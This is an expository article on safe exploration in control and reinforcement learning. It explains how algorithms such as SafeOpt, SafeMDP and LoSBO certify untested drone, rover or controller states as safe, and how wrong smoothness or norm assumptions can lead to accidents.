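# Checking what a model predicts about dangerous states without entering them

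## A prediction that cannot safely be tested

Drones, driverless cars, power-plant controllers and many other automatic systems choose what to do by predicting where each action would lead. The predictions come from a model of the surroundings, which engineers derive from physics, fit to data, or both. Engineers can usually find and correct errors in the model by comparing its predictions with what happens when the system acts. Errors about danger are harder to catch, because the same check would put the system in the situation the model is meant to help it avoid. To get around this, researchers in control engineering and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards) extrapolate from safe data, explore in small steps with a retreat ready, prove properties of a model, or use evidence from simulators, accident records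 and people. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing observation, and its reliability depends largely on how believable that assumption is.

### States, models and safe sets

A system's *state* is the set of numbers its future depends on. For a drone that moves only up and down, height and vertical speed are enough. An *action* is a command, such as the drone's rotor thrust, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state, or a probability distribution over next states, from the present state and action. A *world model* is a dynamics model used in place of the real environment, often by predicting what a camera will see. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, writes the real process as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),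 where x is the state at step k, u is the action and w is a disturbance such as a gust. Nobody knows f exactly, so designers use an approximation, and the tutorial includes the approximation's error in w along with the wind.

The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as failure. The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can keep the system out of the unsafe set permanently. Many states belong to neither. A drone 10 cm above the floor and falling at 5 m/s has not crashed, but no policy can prevent the crash. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the same point about robots that have not hit an obstacle but can no longer avoid it.

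*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes a small simulated gas turbine in which more fuel brings more power but also a "humming" that can damage the machine. Except when it is very faint, the humming multiplies at every step by twice the fuel setting, and the controller can lower that setting by only 0.05 per step. From the top setting of 0.95, the humming therefore grows nearly eighteenfold even if the controller cuts fuel as fast as it can. In many states with a good reward and a tolerable noise level, the controller can already no longer prevent damage.

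### One drone, two models

Suppose a drone has flown only above 1 m. Without disturbances, it can brake a descent at 5 m/s² at full thrust. In Model A, the air never accelerates the drone downward by more than 1.5 m/s², at any height. Model B is identical above 1 m, but below 1 m the air accelerates the drone downward at 3 m/s². The drone is at 0.8 m, descending at 2 m/s, and begins to brake. Does it hit the floor?

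The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the net deceleration. In Model A's worst case, a is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 m/s², so the drone stops in about 0.57 m, 0.23 m above the floor. Under Model B, a is only 2 m/s², so the drone needs 1.0 m to stop but has only 0.8 m, and it hits the floor at about 0.9 m/s.

The flight logs have no bearing on which answer is right. The likelihood of a flight under a model is a product with one factor per time step: the probability that the model assigned to the next state that actually came. For a flight above 1 m every factor is the same number under both models, so the products are equal too. Bayes' rule, with D for the logs, reads

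P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)],

and the ratio in the first bracket is 1. An engineer who started at nine to one in favour of Model A is still at nine to one after ten flights, and after ten million.

The models also disagree about whether some states above 1 m are safe, even though they describe the air there identically. In Model A's worst case, a drone at 1.2 m, descending at 2.6 m/s, stops 23 cm above the floor. Under Model B, with the same worst case above 1 m, the drone crosses the 1 m line at 2.3 m/s and needs another 1.3 m to stop, so it can't avoid hitting the floor. The starting state is therefore in the safe set only under Model A.

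Even a slow descent below 1 m may not be a safe test. If only Models A and B were possible, the drone could cross the line at 0.2 m/s and measure the pull, since it could stop from that speed within a centimetre even under Model B. But the logs fit equally well with a Model C, in which the pull below 1 m is 6 m/s², more than the rotors can overcome. If C is true, a drone that goes below the line at any speed ends up on the floor. We would have to rule out C before we could know the slow test was safe, and flights above 1 m cannot rule it out.

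Air near the ground does behave differently, though it typically adds lift. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, wanted a drone to land smoothly despite this effect. To collect data, they first had an expert pilot fly it by hand through the difficult region, at heights from 0.05 to 1.5 m. These flights covered vertical speeds only between −1 and 1 m/s. The team trained two neural networks on the data, one with a cap on how steeply its output could change and one without, and compared their predictions for descents between 1 and 2 m/s, where there were no data. The capped network's predictions were much smoother there. In flight, the uncapped network could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash, though the paper does not trace the crashes to those speeds.

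### What could favour one model over the other

The doubt between A and B is *epistemic uncertainty*, uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and that observation could reduce. A second of flight at 0.8 m would remove most of the doubt about the pull. By contrast, after a thousand flights an engineer may know exactly how often each strength of gust occurs and still be unable to predict the next one. A common way to represent epistemic uncertainty is a set of plausible models. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) keeps every dynamics function f that satisfies |f − μ| ≤ βσ at all states and actions, where μ is the best estimate, σ its error bar and β a safety margin. New data shrink the set. The paper's guarantees require that the true dynamics lie inside it with high probability.

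Shrinking the set in places where nobody has been requires a link between those places and the data. The most common link is the *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit L on how fast a function's value can change per unit of distance: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| for every pair of points. Suppose the downward push on the drone depends only on height and is at most 1.5 m/s² at the 1 m line. If L is 1 m/s² per metre, the push can reach at most 2.5 m/s² at the floor, and the drone braking from 0.8 m stops about 12 cm above it. If L is 2, the push can reach 3.5 m/s² and the drone may hit the floor. Whether the drone is sure to stop in time therefore depends on L, and the flights above 1 m do not determine L for the air below. Shi and colleagues can enforce their limit because they impose it on the network, whereas Wendl and colleagues assume that the real dynamics obey a limit and that the designer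 knows it.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives an estimate and an error bar at every point, with wider bars far from data. How fast the bars widen depends on the kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at any two points are correlated. For a given kernel and noise level, the error bar depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. A log with calm air just above 1 m and a log with the first signs of trouble there would therefore give the same error bar at 0.5 m. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the risk of choosing a poor kernel with a car on bumpy ground, where one stretch has no measurements. With a well-tuned kernel, the error band widens over that gap, but a badly chosen one can distort the estimate and leave the band too narrow, so a user could trust a wrong estimate.

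### The error that surfaces and the error that stays hidden

A model can make two kinds of error about danger. A *false-safe error* is predicting that a dangerous state or action is safe, and a *false-danger error* is predicting that a safe one is dangerous. If the engineers trust Model A and Model B is true, they discover the false-safe error when the drone hits the floor.

If they adopt Model C and Model A is true, the planner keeps the drone above 1 m forever. Every flight matches Model C's predictions and there are no accidents, but the flights provide no evidence that the air below 1 m is harmless. The mistake matters because a drone that may never go below 1 m cannot land.

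Learning theorists call the problem of learning from this one-sided feedback apple tasting, and *Apple Tasting* (2023) traces it to Helmbold and colleagues. A learner sees apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each, but gets no feedback on the apples it discards. Helmbold and colleagues started with a learner that, with full feedback, makes at most M₊ mistakes of tasting bad apples and M₋ mistakes of discarding good ones. They showed how to convert it into one that needs no feedback on discards and makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average over T apples. Only the second term grows with T, and if M₋ is 4, that term reaches 400 over ten thousand apples. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses which item to judge next, as a robot choosing its own experiments would, but it still gets no feedback when it predicts 0, which corresponds to discarding.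 Learners in these models can get the missing feedback by tasting some apples that look bad, which risks only an unpleasant mouthful. A drone has no similarly harmless test available if Model C might be true.

False-danger errors persist even when a system explores carefully and learns as it goes. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study the "feasible zone", the set of state-action pairs from which a system can stay within its limits under every outcome the uncertain model allows. The largest such zone may consist of disconnected parts. Exploration that starts in one part will probably find only that part, and reaching another requires a new start there. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about policies. The set of truly safe policies is in general disconnected,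 and a system that runs only safe policies cannot discover the detached parts.

The gas-turbine experiments by Hans and colleagues include a mild case. When they learned their fallback controller from a short demonstration of 324 steps, it was less safe than it could have been. The exploration program then rejected actions as unsafe earlier than necessary and explored fewer states. No damage occurred, and in a real plant no alarm would have alerted the operators to the missed exploration.

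### Three questions about a dangerous region

"Is the model right about danger?" bundles together questions that call for different evidence.

One question is where danger begins. At 0.8 m, Model A puts the highest survivable descent speed at about 2.4 m/s and Model B puts it at about 1.8 m/s. Braking tests that start slow and get faster can provide evidence about this limit from the safe side, provided that there is no danger like the one in Model C at speeds below it.

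No number of successful flights can show what happens inside the region, such as whether a drone that hits the floor at 0.9 m/s will scuff a leg or shatter a rotor. Drop tests, accident reports and crash simulations might. The answer makes no difference to a planner whose only rule is to avoid the floor, but it becomes important once the planner has to weigh a small risk of hitting the floor against, say, a battery that is about to run out.

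Whether a drone can get back from a state, its *returnability*, depends on the recovery controller as well as on the air. Hans and colleagues include this property in their definitions. They call a transition fatal if it does damage, a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there, and a state critical if a way out still exists but at least one available action would lose it. A cautious explorer most needs to know the boundary between critical and supercritical states. Someone can know the position of the floor to the millimetre and still not know which side of that boundary a descending drone is on.

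### How safe exploration got its name

In 2008, Hans and colleagues, working mainly at Siemens, set out to "define and address the problem of safe exploration" for industrial plants. The usual methods learned by sometimes acting at random, which would eventually lead to a damaging action. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) challenged the standard theory's assumption that a system can always get from any state to any other. They objected that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place, and added that learning about states and actions before visiting them is "critical for safety".

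*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then made safe exploration part of the AI safety research agenda. The paper acknowledges that designers can often hard-code a way to avoid danger, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is less likely for an agent running a power grid. The paper also suggests that a little prior knowledge can help a lot, since someone who knows very little about tigers can still tell that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) is less hopeful and presents its theorem as "a fundamental negative result" for the field. In the current formulation by Wendl and colleagues, a learner may perform poorly while it learns, but it must satisfy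 the safety constraint in every episode, including the first.

### Why a proof does not settle it

A mathematical proof of safety can cover every case without trying any of them, but it applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold there. The calculation above proves that full thrust at 0.8 m and 2 m/s stops the drone before the floor if the downward push never exceeds 1.5 m/s². This is true in Model A, but whether it applies to the drone depends on the push below 1 m, which nobody has measured. More powerful methods have the same limitation. Schoellig and colleagues note that stability guarantees are valid only under their respective assumptions, and the value function in Derajić's dissertation identifies the states where collision is unavoidable "under the assumed models".

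The proof is still useful because it shows exactly what one has to find out. The same calculation can be worked backwards to give the largest push that the drone can withstand. The drone stops in time as long as the push, averaged over the last 0.8 m, stays below 2.5 m/s². An engineer could check whether it does by running a wind-tunnel test or asking a manufacturer, without flying this drone near the floor.

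Without that kind of outside help, a system has to rely on its own data, and Yang and colleagues prove a limit on what those data can achieve. Once the system occupies the largest feasible zone that its present model permits, it can enlarge the zone only if the model rules out some outcome it now allows for a state and action outside the zone. All the system's data come from inside the zone, so they can rule out outcomes outside it only if some assumption links the dynamics there to the dynamics inside. Almost every method of safe exploration makes this link by assuming some form of continuity.

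## Extending the known-safe region from its edge

The simplest continuity assumption is a limit on slope, the Lipschitz constant L. Suppose the drone hovers at 1 m and measures a disturbance of −0.5 m/s², where negative means the air pushes it down. If the disturbance depends only on height and changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre, then at 0.5 m it can be no worse than −0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −1.5 m/s². This gives the engineers a worst case for a height the drone has never visited. Even if the downward push grows as fast as the limit allows, the descent on which Models A and B disagreed ends about 23 cm above the floor.

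The slope limit rules out Model B, whose pull jumps to 3 m/s² just below 1 m, because no finite limit permits a jump. The reading alone could not rule it out, since it fits both models equally well. If a jump seems unrealistic for real air, Model B can be smoothed so that the pull climbs from 0.5 to 3 m/s² between 1 m and 0.9 m, a slope of 25 m/s² per metre. With the same reading, a limit of 2 excludes this smoother model and a limit of 30 allows it. If the engineers set the limit too low, their calculation can show that a descent is safe when it would end in a crash.

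If the limit is right, the drone can use each certified height as the base for the next measurement. A height counts as safe for hovering if the downward push there is at most 1.5 m/s², the most that Model A allows. The drone may then descend slowly to 0.5 m, a test that was too risky while Model C was still possible. Suppose the true push grows by 1 m/s² per metre, half as fast as the limit permits. At 0.5 m the drone measures −1.0, which leaves a margin of 0.5 and certifies another 25 cm. At 25 cm it measures −1.25, which certifies another 12.5 cm. The steps shrink with the margin because the engineers must still allow for a slope of 2 m/s² per metre. If the instrument is accurate only to within 0.05 m/s², they must subtract that from the margin too, and the descent stalls about 5 cm above the floor, even though the remaining heights are also safe by this standard.

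### SafeOpt, step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this kind of stepping into an algorithm called SafeOpt. They had in mind problems such as choosing an electrode pattern to stimulate an injured spinal cord, where some patterns help and others cause pain. Each possible setting x has an unknown value f(x), which can be measured only with noise. SafeOpt searches for the setting with the highest value, and every setting it tries must have a value of at least h, the safety threshold.

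1. The user supplies a seed set of settings already known to be safe. Without one, the first test would be a gamble.
2. A Gaussian process fitted to the measurements gives every setting a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x). The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so l never falls and u never rises.
3. The algorithm certifies a new setting x′ if some certified setting x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance and L is the Lipschitz constant. This is the drone calculation with the measurement error already subtracted.
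4. It lists the "expanders", the certified settings where a good result could certify something new. A setting x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′. It also lists the certified settings that could still turn out to be the best.
5. From both lists together, it tests the setting with the widest gap between its bounds, then goes back to step 2. The user can stop it once the widest gap is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.

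Expanders need a separate list because settings at the edge of the safe region often have poor values, and an algorithm that only looks for high values may not test them. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a variant that always tested the certified setting with the highest upper bound. In some runs, the variant neglected low-value settings just above the threshold, never expanded the safe region past them, and got stuck at a mediocre setting.

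The trials used artificial functions, film ratings, and muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, recorded over 351 stimulations. A standard optimiser with no safety rule soon crossed the threshold on the ratings and the rat data. SafeOpt explored a large part of what it could safely reach, and with the film ratings it very rarely made an unsafe choice. These rare unsafe choices are consistent with its guarantee, which holds only with high probability.

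Sui and colleagues also point out that the algorithm can drop L and certify any setting whose own lower bound is above h. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modified SafeOpt this way to tune the controllers of small drones, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that several popular variants compute the safe set without L. These versions still assume smoothness, but only through the kernel.

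### Getting back from a test

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other, but a rover has to drive to its test point over safe ground and needs a way out afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel had already defined this requirement in general terms. Suppose the operators may recall the rover at any moment. An exploration plan is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then bring the rover home from wherever it is with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events along the way and uncertainty about the terrain.

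This definition is rather elaborate because simpler ones fail. Labeling individual states and actions as safe is not enough, because safety depends on the whole plan. An action with a small chance of stranding the rover may be acceptable once but ruinous if the rover repeats it all day. Requiring only that a way home exist is not enough either, because the rover may be unable to identify it. If a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other a trap, and the rover has no information about which is which, it has an even chance of being trapped if it drives in, even though a way home exists.

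Planning with an average of the possible models can also make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always open or permanently locked. In the average model, each attempt to get through has a 50% chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three ways to satisfy it. They build a map whose route home passes through one state for each condition. The explorer can leave a state only if the matching variable is true, and it does not know which variables are true. It has some chance of getting home exactly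 when the 3SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for finding safe plans on every map would therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly, along with the many other hard problems that can be translated into 3SAT.

To get around this, they still plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. If a move either always works or never does, and q is the probability that it works, the penalty is 2q(1 − q). They prove that the chance of return computed this way is never higher than the true one. In one example, the rover considers a square from which the way back is open for four of the five equally likely heights of an unseen neighbour. The true chance of return is 0.8, but the average model without the penalty gives 1, because in that model the rover can retry until the move works. With the penalty of 0.32, the computed chance v satisfies v = 0.8 −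 0.32 + 0.2v, which gives 0.6. Consistent with this, their explorer refuses the move when δ, the required chance of return, is 1 and makes it when δ is 0.6 or less. The method overestimates the risk of failure as 40% instead of 20%, so with δ at 0.7 it would reject a move that meets the requirement.

They tried the method on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with heights taken from orbital images and averaged over 20 m squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. They scored each 15,000-step run by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as a drop in entropy. An explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The safe explorer scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A constraint computed from the plain average model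 did as badly as no constraint, even with δ at 0.98. The safe explorer planned more slowly, averaging roughly 5 to 11 seconds per step against 1.6 seconds for the unconstrained one.

The constrained explorer could learn more than the unconstrained one because the usual guarantees of fast exploration don't hold when a system can't recover from its mistakes.

### SafeMDP and the Mars rover

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines SafeOpt's way of certifying points with the requirement that the rover have a way back. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, avoids the hard computation by assuming that the rover's moves are known and not random. "Up" always leads to the next square up, and the only unknown is whether going there is safe. Checking for a way back then only requires searching for a path on a map, which computers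 do quickly.

A state joins the rover's permitted set only if the measurements and the slope limit certify it as safe, and the rover can reach it in one move from the current set and return to that set through certified states. The algorithm then picks the most uncertain expander in the set, sends the rover there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the set. It stops when no expander has an uncertainty above ε.

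The team tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a 120 m by 70 m piece of Mars, divided into 1 m squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30° (about 58 cm per square), but the algorithm used a limit of 25° (about 47 cm) to leave a margin. Driving downhill counted as safe. The rover started on fairly flat ground. One side had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater it could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

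SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action, and it went around the crater. Four simpler methods did much worse:

- Without the requirement of a way back, the rover soon reached a place from which no safe path led to its next target.
- Without the safety threshold, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action.
- Random driving also ended in an unsafe action.
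- Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

The comparison is good evidence that a rover needs both the threshold and a way back. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the team ran a less cautious version of the algorithm than the theorem covers. They used the Gaussian process bounds directly to decide what was safe and kept the Lipschitz constant only for finding expanders. They also tuned the kernel to get both safety and good coverage, and fixed the factor β at 2. The square root of β sets the width of the error bars, so by the paper's formula they extend about 1.4 standard deviations each way. A normally distributed quantity falls further than that below its mean about 8% of the time.

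The theorem requires β = 2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ), where B limits how rough the function can be, γ measures how much the data could reveal about it, t counts the measurements and δ is now the permitted chance of failure. With δ at 5% and γ at 1, β is above 8,000 at the first measurement, which means error bars of about 90 standard deviations. A rover with error bars that wide would hardly move, and Turchetta and colleagues say they chose less conservative values to show that safety is achievable in practice.

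*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the explicit slope limit but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a radius λ. The error bar has a noise part, which shrinks as measurements accumulate, and a fixed part, L·λ, which allows for how much the function may vary within the radius. If there are no measurements within the radius of a state, the error bar is infinite, and the algorithm can certify that state only by applying the slope limit from a neighbouring state.

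On Martian terrain, one-sixth of which was unsafe, Murali and colleagues' algorithm certified nearly three times as many states as an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. It had no violations, while the earlier method had one. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for the earlier method, though it generally needs more iterations. The team kept the settings from their trials on an artificial random grid, including L, so the lack of violations doesn't show that L was a true limit for the Martian slopes.

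Both algorithms assume that a move always ends where the map predicts, but a rover on sand may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows moves with random outcomes if the probabilities are known. A state then counts as completely safe only if the robot can get there and back without leaving safe ground. If the outcomes of moves are unknown, the robot has to learn them as it explores, as in the work of Yang and colleagues.

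### What the theorems promise

The guarantees in SafeMDP's theorem hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. The rover never enters a state below the threshold. After a finite number of measurements, the set of states it may visit contains every state that a chain of certified steps can reach when each value is known to within ε. That set never contains a state that such a chain could not reach with perfect measurements. Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt finds a setting whose value is within ε of the best in the corresponding region. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the idea to systems that move continuously and proves convergence, up to a tolerance, to the region from which the system can return.

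In SafeMDP's bound, halving the error tolerance ε at least quadruples the number of measurements. The bound also grows with the size of the reachable region and with how quickly the function may change from one state to the next.

Turchetta and colleagues call this complete exploration, but it covers only the region that certified steps can reach from the start. In the drone example, that region ended 5 cm above the floor because of measurement error. Sui and colleagues observe that no algorithm that learns values only to within ε could certify anything beyond this region, so choosing tests more cleverly would not help. To go further, the engineers would need a more accurate instrument, a tighter slope limit or another safe place to start.

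### Safe ground behind a dangerous gap

A robot explores a corridor of eight cells, starting in cell 1. A cell is safe if its safety value is at least 0, and the value changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next. The robot's measurements are exact. The values in cells 1 to 4 are 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The reading in cell 1 shows that cells 2 and 3 are safe, and the reading in cell 3 shows that cell 4 is safe. Given the reading in cell 4, cell 5 could be as low as −0.5, so the robot stops in cell 4. The table gives the true values of the remaining cells and what the robot can infer about them.

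| Cell | True value | Values that fit the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 (dangerous) | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 (dangerous) | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 (safe) | −2.5 to 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 (safe) | −3.5 to 4.5 |

Cells 7 and 8 are safe, but the robot will never certify them. Letting it jump between cells, as in SafeOpt, would not help. A reading certifies every cell within a certain distance, so a reading at cell 4 can't certify cell 7 without also certifying the dangerous cells in between.

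The robot also never learns that there is any danger. The range of possible values widens by 2 with every cell, so cell 6 might be safe, slightly below the threshold or far below it. A corridor with a value of 0.5 in every cell from 4 onwards would give the same readings, and the robot would stop at the same place.

With a slope limit alone, measurements at safe points can extend the region known to be safe, but they can never prove that anything outside it is dangerous. To prove that a cell is dangerous, the robot would need a reading so low that even the steepest permitted rise could not bring that cell up to the threshold. But every reading comes from a safe cell, so it is already at or above the threshold. The robot therefore cannot distinguish a false-danger error from a correct warning. SafeMDP's rover had a mild version of this problem. It stayed off some safe ground near the crater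 because the model would have needed more data to certify it.

One remedy is to start from more places. SafeOpt accepts a seed set with points on both sides of a gap, if someone can confirm that those points are safe. SafeMDP needs safe paths between all its starting states, so exploring the far side would require a separate run and a way to get a rover there. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt and its relatives can start from a seed set of any size, but their safe set is not guaranteed to grow to include the best setting. Its own algorithm avoids this problem by placing stronger conditions on the seed set, so the user must know more before the first test.

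Sensors that work at a distance can also help. Moldovan and Abbeel let their simulated rover measure the height of ground it had not reached, with an assumed error of about 10 cm at 100 m. A rover like that can map the far side of a crater, and much of the inside, from the rim. The drone can't sense the air near the floor this way, because a camera shows the floor but not how hard the air will push at 20 cm.

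## When the assumed smoothness is wrong

Besides the slope limit L, SafeOpt and its relatives need a second number to describe how smooth the unknown function is. Engineers must choose both before the first test. The second number sets the width of the error bars around the Gaussian process's estimate, and if it is too small, a setting can pass every check and still cause an accident.

### How a norm bound sets the error bars

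The error bars are μ(x) ± β·σ(x), the estimate plus or minus β standard deviations. The factor β is the sum of a constant B and a term for measurement noise, so it equals B when the measurements are exact.

B is an upper limit on the *norm* of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the collection of functions that one can build from the kernel. Such a function is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), or a limit of such sums. The norm of a finite sum is

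‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

A function that changes sharply over a short distance needs large weights of opposite sign, which give it a large norm. This is easiest to see with the exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = e^(−|x − x′|). For a function that is zero at both ends of its range, the squared norm is then

‖f‖² = ½ ∫ (f′(x)² + f(x)²) dx,

so steep stretches add a great deal to it.

### A dip between two tests

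Suppose engineers are tuning one setting of the drone's controller on a scale from 0 to 1. They expect the drone to stop its test descent 20 cm above the floor. Let f(x) be the clearance in centimetres at setting x, minus 20, so the drone hits the floor if f(x) falls to −20. The engineers test the settings 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the clearance is exactly 20 cm each time. The Gaussian process then estimates that f is zero everywhere.

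With the exponential kernel, σ is 0.316 at a setting of 0.5, and whether that setting counts as safe depends on the B the engineers chose. With B = 40, the error bar is about ±12.6 cm and the setting passes with 7 cm to spare, but with B = 70, the error bar is about ±22 cm and the setting fails.

Suppose that settings near 0.5 make the frame vibrate. The true f is zero up to 0.4, falls in a straight line to −20 at 0.5, and returns to zero by 0.6. The slope in the dip is 200 cm per unit, so ‖f‖² is slightly more than ½ × 200² × 0.2 = 4,000, and the norm is about 63. The engineers who assumed B = 40 approve the setting, and the drone hits the floor.

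Nothing in the six results could have warned them. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the general relation for exact measurements:

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

Here s is the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the data, and P(x) depends only on the kernel and on where the tests were. Because f also passes through the data, its norm is at least ‖s‖, and nothing more about its norm can be inferred from the data. In the example s is zero everywhere, so the engineers learn only that the norm of f is not negative.

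A test at 0.5 would expose this dip, but another dip of the same depth and half the width could lie between 0.4 and 0.5 and fit all seven results. Its norm would be about 89. Because a dip can be arbitrarily narrow, no finite number of tests can put an upper limit on the norm. Nor can they put one on the slope. The steepest slope between any two of the six original results is zero, while the true function's steepest slope is 200.

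Sharp changes are also more likely where danger begins. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system whose error is multiplied by a constant a at every step. After 100,000 steps, an initial error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. An engineer who tested only values of a well below 1 would see the final error barely change.

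### What happened when the bound was wrong

Christian Fiedler and three colleagues tested the consequences in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. As far as they could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants, like the SafeMDP trials, had replaced the valid formula for β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

The team first checked whether β = 2 gives error bars that contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the function fell outside the error bars at one or more points for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so β = 2 worked far better for some functions than for others.

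They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with only 20 tests per run. In the table, "final performance" is the chosen setting's value on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the best possible value (100%). LoSBO is the team's algorithm, explained below.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
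| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs using the rule of thumb broke the safety limit. No runs broke it when the algorithm used the true norm. When it used a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs did, although its settings were supposed to limit failures to at most 1% of runs, or about 100.

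The averages are much better, and for the bound of 2.5 the average is below 1%. But SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer tuning one machine can't know whether it resembles the worst function or a typical one.

A correct norm bound does not help much if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler's team used a kernel whose length scale (roughly, the distance over which values stay correlated) was four times too long, SafeOpt again broke the safety limit, even with the norm bound set to the true norm.

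### Why a very large bound is no cure

Choosing a very large B guards against underestimating the norm, but it can stop the search from reaching new settings. In the controller example, suppose the engineers have tested a single setting and found f = 0. With B at 63, the true norm of the function with the dip, that test certifies settings up to about 0.05 away. With B ten times larger, it certifies only those within 0.0005. If the controller accepts settings only in steps of 0.01, the search can't move beyond the first setting.

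Measurement noise makes this worse, because even a tested setting has an error bar, and a larger B widens it. Doubling the correct bound in the experiments above stopped more than two-thirds of runs before they started. In an illustration by Tokmak and colleagues, a bound five times the true norm left the algorithm with no setting it could test.

It is also hard to say what counts as huge. An engineer may have some idea of how many centimetres of clearance a small change of setting could remove, but no similar sense of what a norm of 63 means. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), engineers cannot currently derive a reliable upper bound on the norm from the knowledge they usually have. They also cannot find a good value by trial and error, because a failed trial would cause the accident they are trying to prevent.

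Researchers still assume a known norm, for instance in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), because they need some assumption of this sort. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), which also assumes a known bound, notes that estimating how data affect the worst-case model error is impossible in general.

### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit alone

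Fiedler's team proposed to take the norm out of the safety check. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a test at setting xₜ with reading yₜ, it adds to the safe set every setting x for which

yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h,

with d and h as in SafeOpt.

The true value at xₜ is at least yₜ − E, because the error is at most E. The value at x is lower than the value at xₜ by at most L·d(xₜ, x), because of the slope limit. So f(x) is at least yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x), which is at least h. If the starting settings are safe, every setting that LoSBO adds later is therefore safe. This holds with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

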